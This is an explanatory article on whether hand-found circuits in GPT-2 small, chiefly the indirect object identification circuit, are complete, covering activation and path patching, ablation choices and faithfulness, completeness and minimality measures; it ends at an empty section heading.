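# Are hand-found circuits in language models complete? Gradient-based attribution and the search for missing components

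## Attention heads, MLP layers, circuits and activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out by studying its internal computations. Researchers usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that they think is responsible for it. They found the first circuits in language models by hand, switching off or swapping one part of a model at a time, measuring how the answer changed, and tracing the effects backwards from the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find the best-known circuit, a set of 26 units called attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

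The usual evidence for such a circuit is that it gives much the same answers as the whole model when everything else is turned off. But a circuit that passes this test may not contain everything the model uses. A model could have two mechanisms that each suffice for the task, and a circuit containing only one of them would still give the right answers. Stating the question of completeness precisely requires some background on how these models work and how researchers experiment on them.

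### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The model keeps one vector for each token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. At the start this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. Its final state is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the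 layers. Each layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. First comes the attention layer, which in GPT-2 small consists of 12 attention heads working in parallel, and then the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). If *x* is the stream on entry, *h*ⱼ the output of head *j* and *m* the output of the MLP layer, then, leaving out some normalisation steps, the layer computes

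*y* = *x* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ(*x*), and then *x*ₙₑₓₜ = *y* + *m*(*y*).

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one token position to another. Each head performs two computations that researchers can study separately. The first determines which positions the head reads from. At each position, the head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors for that position and every earlier one, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. These weights are called the attention pattern, and the QK matrix determines how the head scores each pair of positions. The second computation determines what the head writes. The OV matrix transforms the vector at each source position, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at the query's position. For example, if a head at the last word of a sentence puts nearly all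 its weight on "Mary" and its OV matrix copies names, the head raises the logit of "Mary". If the head attended to another name instead, the same OV matrix would copy that name.

Programmers usually implement a layer's attention heads together, stacking their results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as running each head separately and adding the outputs, so researchers can treat one head as a separate unit and remove it while leaving the others in place.

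The MLP layer works at each token position separately. It passes the vector through a hidden layer, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, applies a non-linear function, and adds the result back to the stream. An MLP layer therefore cannot copy a name from earlier in the sentence, though it can transform what a head has copied. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. The 26-head circuit also contains no MLP layers.

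GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers, for a total of 156 components. The standard notation gives the layer and then the head, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### The indirect object task

The 26 heads are involved in a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling them in from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of common places and objects. Each of these words is a single token, so each role falls at the same position in every sentence made from a given template.

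Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name is only 49%. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library that gives researchers access to a model's internal values, has an example that shows how both can be true. Its prompt opens "After John and Mary went to the store" and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%. The word "the" ranks slightly above "John", and it is also a valid continuation, since the sentence could end with "the neighbours". The logit difference leaves out such continuations. Here it is 2.74, which corresponds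 to odds of about 15 to 1 for "Mary" over "John".

The logit difference is useful because it cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as whatever part of the model determines that a name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so the contributions of separate components roughly add up. Probabilities are not linear in this way, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so an intervention that merely damages a confidently wrong model can look like a repair.

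The average also depends on the prompts. Munigety (2026, *From Correlation to Cause*) reran the task on GPT-2 small with 16 names and got a mean of 3.73. Small differences in this average between studies are therefore weak evidence about the model.

### Circuits and how to run one

To define a circuit, researchers treat the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the parts that compute something, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second reads the first's output. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), writes the model as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*) with nodes *V* and edges *E*, and defines a circuit as a subgraph *C* = (*V*꜀, *E*꜀), with *V*꜀ ⊆ *V* and *E*꜀ ⊆ *E*, that carries out a coherent piece of computation. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Heads and MLP layers are the common choice, according to *Many Circuits,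 One Mechanism* by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), though individual neurons can also be nodes. Wang and colleagues divide the heads further, treating each head at each token position as a node. Any of these choices produces many edges, because the residual stream carries every output forward and each component can read from all those in earlier layers.

Researchers can't run a circuit on its own, because its components take their input from the residual stream, to which all the model's other components also contribute. So they run the full model and ablate every node outside the circuit, which means replacing the node's output with a value meant to carry no information about the task. They treat the ablated model's output as the circuit's output. A circuit's score therefore depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit, and there are three common choices for these values.

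**Zero ablation** sets a component's output to zero. This removes everything the component contributes, including any constant part that later components rely on. Zero is not a neutral value for a component that normally outputs something else, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Even ablating a single head can have a large effect. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, zeroing the value vectors of head 0.8 raises GPT-2 small's average prediction error on one ordinary sentence from 4.00 to 5.45. We can't tell from this increase alone how much the model needed the head's information about this sentence and how much it needed the constant part.

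**Mean ablation** replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. For example, every IOI prompt repeats a name, so if a head signals that a name has occurred twice, averaging over IOI prompts would preserve that signal. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the ABC prompts, which have the same grammar but use three different names. They also averaged within each template separately to keep grammatical information, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

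**Resample ablation** replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt. This removes only the information that differs between the two prompts and substitutes the other prompt's information. Because the model really produces the replacement output, the later layers' inputs tend to stay closer to normal than they do with a zero or an average.

The choice can change the score, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that it may also change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task.

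### Activation patching

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. To find a circuit's components, they mostly use activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run.

The notebook with the zeroed head also works through an IOI case. The clean prompt is the sentence about the bottle of milk with Mary as the giver, so that the right answer is now "John". The corrupted prompt is the version with John as the giver. The two sentences differ in one word. Measured as "John" minus "Mary", the logit difference is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The experiment then takes three runs:

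1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt to get the baseline.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one internal value with the one saved from the clean run, and let the rest of the computation proceed from there.

The result is usually a fraction of the gap:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. The gap here is 7.014, so a patch that made the two names equally likely would score 0.39. The score is negative when a patch pushes the model further towards the wrong name.

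TransformerLens patches the whole residual stream, one layer and one token position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the giver's name matters, because nothing else differs between the prompts. The information stays there until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. Patching single heads narrows the search further. In Munigety's rerun, patching the outputs of heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 at the last word gave the highest recovery, while patching 10.7 had a strong negative effect.

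Patching clean values into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt, replaces one value with its counterpart from the corrupted run, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. This shows which values are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and it is the same operation as resample ablation. The direction hardly matters for the milk sentences because both prompts use the same circuit with the names exchanged, a point that *How to Think About Activation Patching* (Nanda, 2023) makes about prompts of this kind. If a third person does the giving in the corrupted prompt, no name repeats and the model has no indirect object to identify, so the two directions can give different results.

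Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean head and embeddings, while restoring the head alone does not help if "Peace" is still corrupted.

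Trained models show mismatches as well. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a transformer in which clean inputs to the second attention layer fully restore a copying task, yet removing that layer's attention leaves the task largely intact. The second layer's attention can perform the task but is not necessary, because the first attention layer has already written the answer into the residual stream.

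Patching is designed to exclude whatever the two prompts have in common. Any input activates many circuits, most of them irrelevant to the question, and closely matched prompts hold these fixed. But patching may also miss a component that the model uses for the task if that component behaves identically in both runs. Which components can show up depends on how the prompt is corrupted, as examples from Heimersheim and Nanda show. In each row, the clean prompt has the names John, Mary, John, in that order.

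| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can then trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
| Mary, John, Mary | which name it is, but not where it stands, as the position is unchanged |
| John, Mary, Alice | whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all components that deal with the names |

They recommend narrow changes while exploring, to pin down what each component tracks, and broad ones when checking a finished circuit.

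Researchers check a circuit against three criteria. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance on the task. Completeness is whether the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task. Minimality is whether the circuit needs every component it contains. Faithfulness is the easiest to measure because it only requires comparing two average logit differences. But a faithful circuit can be incomplete. The faithfulness test switches off everything outside the circuit, so a good score shows that the task can be done without those components, but the intact model may still use them. Wang and colleagues devised a separate test for completeness that removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model.

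## How the indirect object identification circuit was found by hand

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They began with the heads that directly change the logits of the two names, then looked for the heads that influence those, and continued towards the input. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, rule it out, and copy the remaining name.

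### Path patching

Activation patching alone does not show which later components use a head's output. If a researcher replaces the output of a head in layer 5, every later layer receives a changed input, and the answer may change by any of a large number of routes. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, on chosen receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Each measurement takes four runs:

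1. Run the model on a prompt with different names and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original IOI prompt and save those outputs too.
3. Run it on the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from run 1 and hold every other head at its output from run 2, but let the MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute. Save the values that the receivers would now have.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receivers with the saved values, and let everything after them recompute.

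The change in the logit difference in run 4, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs, measures how much the route from sender to receivers matters. Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks every route through another head but not routes through MLP layers, so an effect counted as direct from one head to another may depend on an MLP layer in between.

The prompt in run 1 is an ABC prompt, with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The sender's replacement output therefore contains no information about the original names and no sign that a name was repeated. In an early version of the work, the team mistakenly ablated heads by substituting averages over IOI prompts. Those averages preserved the sign of repetition, so removing the heads that detect the repeated name had little effect.

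### From the logits back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. At the last word, these heads attend mainly to "Mary". To check that the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied only the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads Name Movers.

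Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These two heads, called Negative Name Movers, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so in the intact model they reduce the preference for the correct name.

A Name Mover copies whichever name it attends to, so an account of the circuit must also explain why it attends to "Mary" rather than "John". Attention depends on the query at the last word and the keys at the names. The key at "Mary" cannot reflect the repetition of "John" later in the sentence, so the team concentrated on the queries. Path patching to the Name Movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team named these four S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the last clause.

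The S-Inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" in two ways. They could signal the name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original repeated name but the two first names swapped in position, it fell to −0.99, and with both signals inverted it fell to −3.16. A simple sum fits all the combinations tested, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

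logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*.

Here *position* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and *name* is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

However, the S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so other heads must bring the position of the first "John" there. Patching to the S-Inhibition heads' values turned up four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, and the team called them Duplicate Token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", here "went". This is the usual pattern of an induction head, a type that Elhage and colleagues had described earlier. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. It relies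 on a Previous Token head, which records at each position what the preceding token was. Patching to the induction heads' keys at "went" turned up two Previous Token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

Two further experiments support these roles. In the first, Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. In the second, they patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the names stood in different positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect,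 so these heads mainly supply the position. Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, which would not help here, and the team did not investigate how they produce a position signal.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) recovered the same connections without patching. Its method runs the model once, then works backwards from the answer, dividing the credit among the components. Over 100 prompts, S-Inhibition heads always appeared among the heads feeding the Name Movers' queries. Duplicate Token and Induction heads each appeared among those feeding the S-Inhibition heads' values at least 95% of the time, and Previous Token heads appeared among those feeding the Induction heads' keys 98% of the time. The median rank was third or better in every case. This is good evidence for the connections in the circuit but weaker evidence that the circuit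 is complete, because the ranking covered only attention heads and left out layer 0, where two of the circuit's heads are.

### The backup heads

Most classes contained several heads that behaved similarly. To check that they had not missed another Name Mover, Wang and colleagues simultaneously ablated the three they had already found. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the search for heads that affect the logits directly, this time with the Name Movers ablated. Heads that had contributed only slightly before now contributed the most. The Negative Name Movers worked against the right answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it. Among the heads that now raised the logit difference, the team excluded those already in another class and kept the eight with the largest effects, using a cut-off of 2%. They described this selection as arbitrary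 and called the eight heads Backup Name Movers.

The eight Backup Name Mover heads behave in different ways. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like Name Movers even when the Name Movers are intact. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. These eight heads complete the list in the published circuit. The table takes its heads and positions from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), with the example sentence filled in.

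| Class | Heads | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
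| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last word | mostly copy names, and matter more once the Name Movers are gone |

The number of heads differs between versions of the paper. The preprint lists 26, and later studies usually use that list as the reference circuit. The abstract in the 2023 proceedings record of ICLR, a machine learning conference, gives 28 heads, also in seven classes, and mentions "projections" among the methods. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who worked on both papers, add that path patching appears only in the preprint. The difference of two heads is small, but it suggests that the boundary of the circuit depended partly on how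 the team looked for it.

### What the search could leave out

Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads, reasoning that the task requires moving information between positions and that only heads can do this. Zhang and colleagues confirm that researchers leave all 12 MLP layers on when they run the circuit on its own. The 26 heads therefore reproduce most of the model's performance with every MLP layer active, and the circuit does not explain what those layers contribute.

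An appendix to the original paper shows that the MLP layers contribute a good deal. Ablating the first one reverses the sign of the average logit difference, so the model tends to prefer the wrong name. Ablating any other MLP layer alone has little effect, but ablating all eleven later ones together lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, about as low as ablating the first does. Testing the later layers one at a time therefore underestimates their combined effect. However, removing so much of the model at once is a crude intervention, and the result doesn't show whether these layers do anything specific to indirect objects.

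A head can receive information through its queries, keys and values, and each route can lead to different heads, so the team also had to choose which routes to follow. For the S-Inhibition heads, the values mattered most, and following them led to heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. In an appendix, the team also examined the keys and found three more heads that help the model, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which a search of the values alone would have missed. They called these heads "fuzzy" because their attention was more spread out, and 0.10 did not show up as a Duplicate Token head on the random tokens.

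The third route, the queries, led to no head with a significant effect. Wang and colleagues do not understand what causes the S-Inhibition heads to attend to the second "John", but they suspect that many components each contribute a little. If so, a search that keeps only large effects will miss all of them. That criterion is hard to avoid when tracing a circuit by hand. The graph of GPT-2 small that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* has about 32,000 edges, and a person can inspect only a small fraction of them.

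*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended path patching to test claims about any set of routes from input to output, and applied it to induction heads in a small two-layer transformer. It found that the textbook account of these heads was not wrong but left out most of what the model was doing. In that account, the current token determines the query, a Previous Token head supplies the key, and the token to be copied supplies the value. These three routes together scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% means doing no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% means matching the original model's loss on every example. Adding less obvious routes, in which first-layer heads pass along information from the same few positions, raised the score to 48.6%.

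Finally, the prompts limit what a search can find. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, because an explanation that holds on one set of inputs may fail on another. The IOI results are averages over 15 templates, and the logit difference varies considerably from prompt to prompt for reasons the team could not identify. They think it likely that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they found the one most active across the whole set. The object being given may also matter. A dog is a plausible recipient of a bone, but a kiss is more likely to go to a person, and the circuit has no components that deal with such differences.

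Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the correct name in the prompt would confuse GPT-2 small. They added a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. As predicted, the model made more mistakes, preferring the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But the S-Inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original analysis does not cover.

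### The greater-than and docstring circuits

Other researchers soon traced circuits in much the same way. According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers typically choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch backwards from the output. The results differ partly because researchers divided their models more or less finely.

Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should favour endings above 32. They measured the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones. The difference averaged 81.7%. For the replacement prompts, they changed the starting year's last two digits to 01, so that a component that normally promotes years above 32 would promote years above 01 instead.

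Unlike the IOI team, they included all 12 MLP layers among the candidates. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. An MLP layer cannot read from earlier positions in the sentence, so the team searched for heads that supply the starting year and found 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. These heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence. The MLP layers then compute which years are greater, so a search confined to attention heads would have missed the comparison step. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also appear in the IOI circuit, as Induction heads. When the rest of the model received the 01 prompts, the circuit reached a probability difference of 72.7%, roughly nine-tenths of the full model's score.

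This search was also incomplete. Hanna and colleagues extended the circuit back to the input by adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, but they traced only what feeds the later heads' keys and values. When they tested the extended circuit, the queries still received correct information from the whole model. The circuit also depended on the form of the prompt. On number sequences such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679" followed by a fifth year and "17", it recovered only 67.8% of the model's performance. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads, 6.1 and 7.11, raised this to 90.3%. The task was still to choose a larger number, but the model used components that the first set of prompts had not revealed.

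The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023, comes from a much smaller model with four layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. The model reads a Python function and the start of its documentation, and must predict the name of the next argument. Zhang and colleagues list the circuit's eight heads as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. With only these heads running, the model predicts the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for guessing. Adding heads 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3 raises the figure to 58%, so Heimersheim and Janiak had already identified useful heads that they left out of the circuit.

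Heads 0.2 and 0.4 are essential to the circuit, but their outputs hardly differ between the clean and corrupted prompts in the main experiments, so patching those outputs could not reveal them. Heimersheim and Janiak found them by studying attention patterns and running extra experiments, and noted that finding any others like them would require a wider range of prompts.

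## How completeness is measured and how the hand-found circuit scored

Wang and colleagues define *F*(*C*) as the average logit difference on IOI prompts when they mean-ablate every attention head outside the circuit *C*. For the whole model *M*, nothing is ablated, and *F*(*M*) is 3.56.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. For the 26-head circuit the difference is 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's score. It uses only 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, because each head runs only at the position where it performs its function.

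The measure compares two averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. A good score therefore does not show that the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a stricter test, which requires the circuit and the model to be equally likely to outperform each other.

A circuit could match the full model perfectly on every prompt and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of heads, *C*₁ and *C*₂, with no head in common. A chain works only if all its heads do, but either chain is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when at least one chain works and 0 when neither does. Then *F*(*M*) = 4 and *F*(*C*₁) = 4, so *C*₁ is perfectly faithful although it leaves out half of the mechanism.

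### Completeness

The omission shows up when the same heads are missing from both the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if, for every subset *K* of *C*, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

is small, where *C* \ *K* means *C* without the heads in *K*. In the imaginary model, the scores are as follows.

| Circuit tested | Heads removed (*K*) | Circuit's score | Model's score | Incompleteness |
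|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C*₁ | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *C*₁ | one head of *C*₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| *C*₁ | all of *C*₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| *C*₁ and *C*₂ | all of *C*₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *C*₁ and *C*₂ | one head of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *K* is empty, the incompleteness score is just the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful.

A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires two averages over the dataset. Wang and colleagues could test only a few, so they chose subsets in three ways:

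- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one whole class at a time, such as all the Name Movers. If the model had substitutes for that class outside the circuit, the model would keep working and the circuit would not.
- They ran a greedy search, which builds up a subset one head at a time. At each step it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and removes one of them. They ran the search ten times and kept the subsets with the largest incompleteness scores.

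The paper describes the greedy search as maximising the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in its appendix picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's own score most. The search may therefore miss the subsets with the highest incompleteness scores, so the largest score it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

The random subsets and the whole classes all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (This is a different quantity from the 87% for faithfulness, where a high figure is good rather than bad.) So the circuit and the model behave very differently when some sets of heads are removed. The random search was unlikely to find these subsets because it drew only ten out of 67 million.

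To see how well the criteria distinguish between circuits, the team also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads: the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition heads, the Previous Token heads, two Induction heads and two Duplicate Token heads. It leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers. Its score is within 0.1 of the model's, so by this measure it is more faithful than the full 26-head circuit. Removing heads at random or by class shows that the naive circuit is incomplete, because the model keeps much more of its score than the naive circuit does. Under greedy search, however, both circuits have similarly large incompleteness scores. Adding the other 13 heads helped the circuit keep its score when a class was removed, but it did not close the largest gaps between the circuit and the model.

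The failure proves that something outside the circuit affects the answer when certain heads are missing, but it does not show what. Both sides of the comparison keep all their MLP layers on, so the difference must come from attention heads. These could be unlisted heads, or listed heads working at other token positions, since the circuit includes each head only at particular positions.

The subsets give little guidance. One consists of two Name Movers (9.9 and 9.6), two Induction heads (5.8 and 5.5) and a Previous Token head (2.2). Wang and colleagues found such mixtures hard to interpret and left them for future work. All four subsets listed contain at least one Induction head and one Previous Token head, which would fit a missing route for detecting the repeated name. But four subsets are few, and the algorithm favours heads with large effects whether or not a route is missing.

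### Minimality

A circuit could pass the completeness test simply by including every head in the model. The minimality criterion rules this out. It requires that for every head *v* in *C* there is some set *K* of other heads in *C* for which

|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|

is large. In other words, removing *v* must make a difference once the heads in *K* are gone. The set *K* is needed because of redundancy. In the imaginary model, removing one head from the two chains together changes nothing, but after *C*₂ is removed, the same step lowers the score from 4 to 0.

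All 26 heads have a minimality score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but the scores vary widely. With all three Duplicate Token heads removed, the circuit scores 0.60. Putting back head 0.1 raises this to 1.90, a difference equal to 37% of the model's score. For the Backup Name Movers 9.0 and 11.9, the difference is only 0.04, or about 1%. These figures are best compared only with one another, because the table that lists them gives the untouched circuit a score of 2.62, while the faithfulness result implies 3.10.

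The criterion is lenient because the researchers choose *K* for each head and need only one that works. A change in score also counts whether the head helps or hurts. For example, with 9.9 and 10.0 removed, also removing the Name Mover 9.6 raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts as evidence that the circuit needs 9.6. The test therefore shows that each head can affect the score when certain other heads are removed, which is weaker than showing that the intact circuit needs that head.

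Removing parts one at a time would be simpler but can fail badly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that shrinks a model's circuit for a behaviour, and tests the resulting circuits by switching off each connection separately. In circuits with at most eight connections, switching off any one of them lowered accuracy by at least 0.05, but in the largest circuit for the docstring task, no single connection had that large an effect.

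### Removing the whole circuit

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) objected in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that a random sample of subsets is an unreliable guide to completeness. Following earlier work on finding subnetworks, they instead removed the whole circuit from the model and measured how well the rest could still do the task.

This is the original criterion with *K* = *C*, so it takes one ablation instead of the millions the full criterion requires. Removing *C* from itself leaves the empty circuit, whose score *F*(∅) is the score with every candidate component ablated. If the circuit is complete, the model without it should score no higher than *F*(∅).

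Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put this measure and faithfulness on a common scale:

faithfulness = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

completeness = (*F*(*M* \ *C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. In the imaginary model, *C*₁ scores 1 on both, so it is faithful but incomplete, while the two chains together score 1 and 0. Other studies reverse the completeness scale. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of the score lost when the circuit is removed, called "kill", so a perfect circuit scores 1.

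Arora and colleagues tested circuits made of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The task was subject-verb agreement, for example continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs, replacing the activations of ablated neurons with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. Only MLP neurons were candidates, so the result doesn't cover other components, and it identifies neurons rather than the connections between them. When the researchers ablated connections instead, they needed about 100,000 to get above 80% faithfulness.

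Removal has given similarly clear results elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed 75 circuits from models in the Pythia family. Accuracy fell to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. Such a fall is more informative next to a control, since removing any large part of a model may do damage. *Circuit Condensation* includes one, and reports these median accuracies:

| Task | Intact model | Circuit removed | Random removal |
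|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On the indirect object task the model chooses between two names, so guessing would score 0.50. Random removal does almost no harm on three of the tasks but lowers the score by 0.12 on agreement, so general damage may explain part of the fall there. These circuits come from models trained to have small circuits, so the results do not show that the 26 heads in GPT-2 small would pass the same test.

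If the model still performs well after removal, either the intact model was already using another mechanism, like *C*₂, or a backup that normally contributes little took over. Neither removal nor the subset test can tell these apart, although only the first clearly involves a component that the model uses and the circuit lacks.

Researchers can also look for a second mechanism directly, by removing the first circuit and repeating the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, did this in four models. It removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, ran the same gradient-based search on what was left, and found only circuits with a faithfulness near zero. This is evidence only against a compact backup that this search method can find.

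### What removal does not detect

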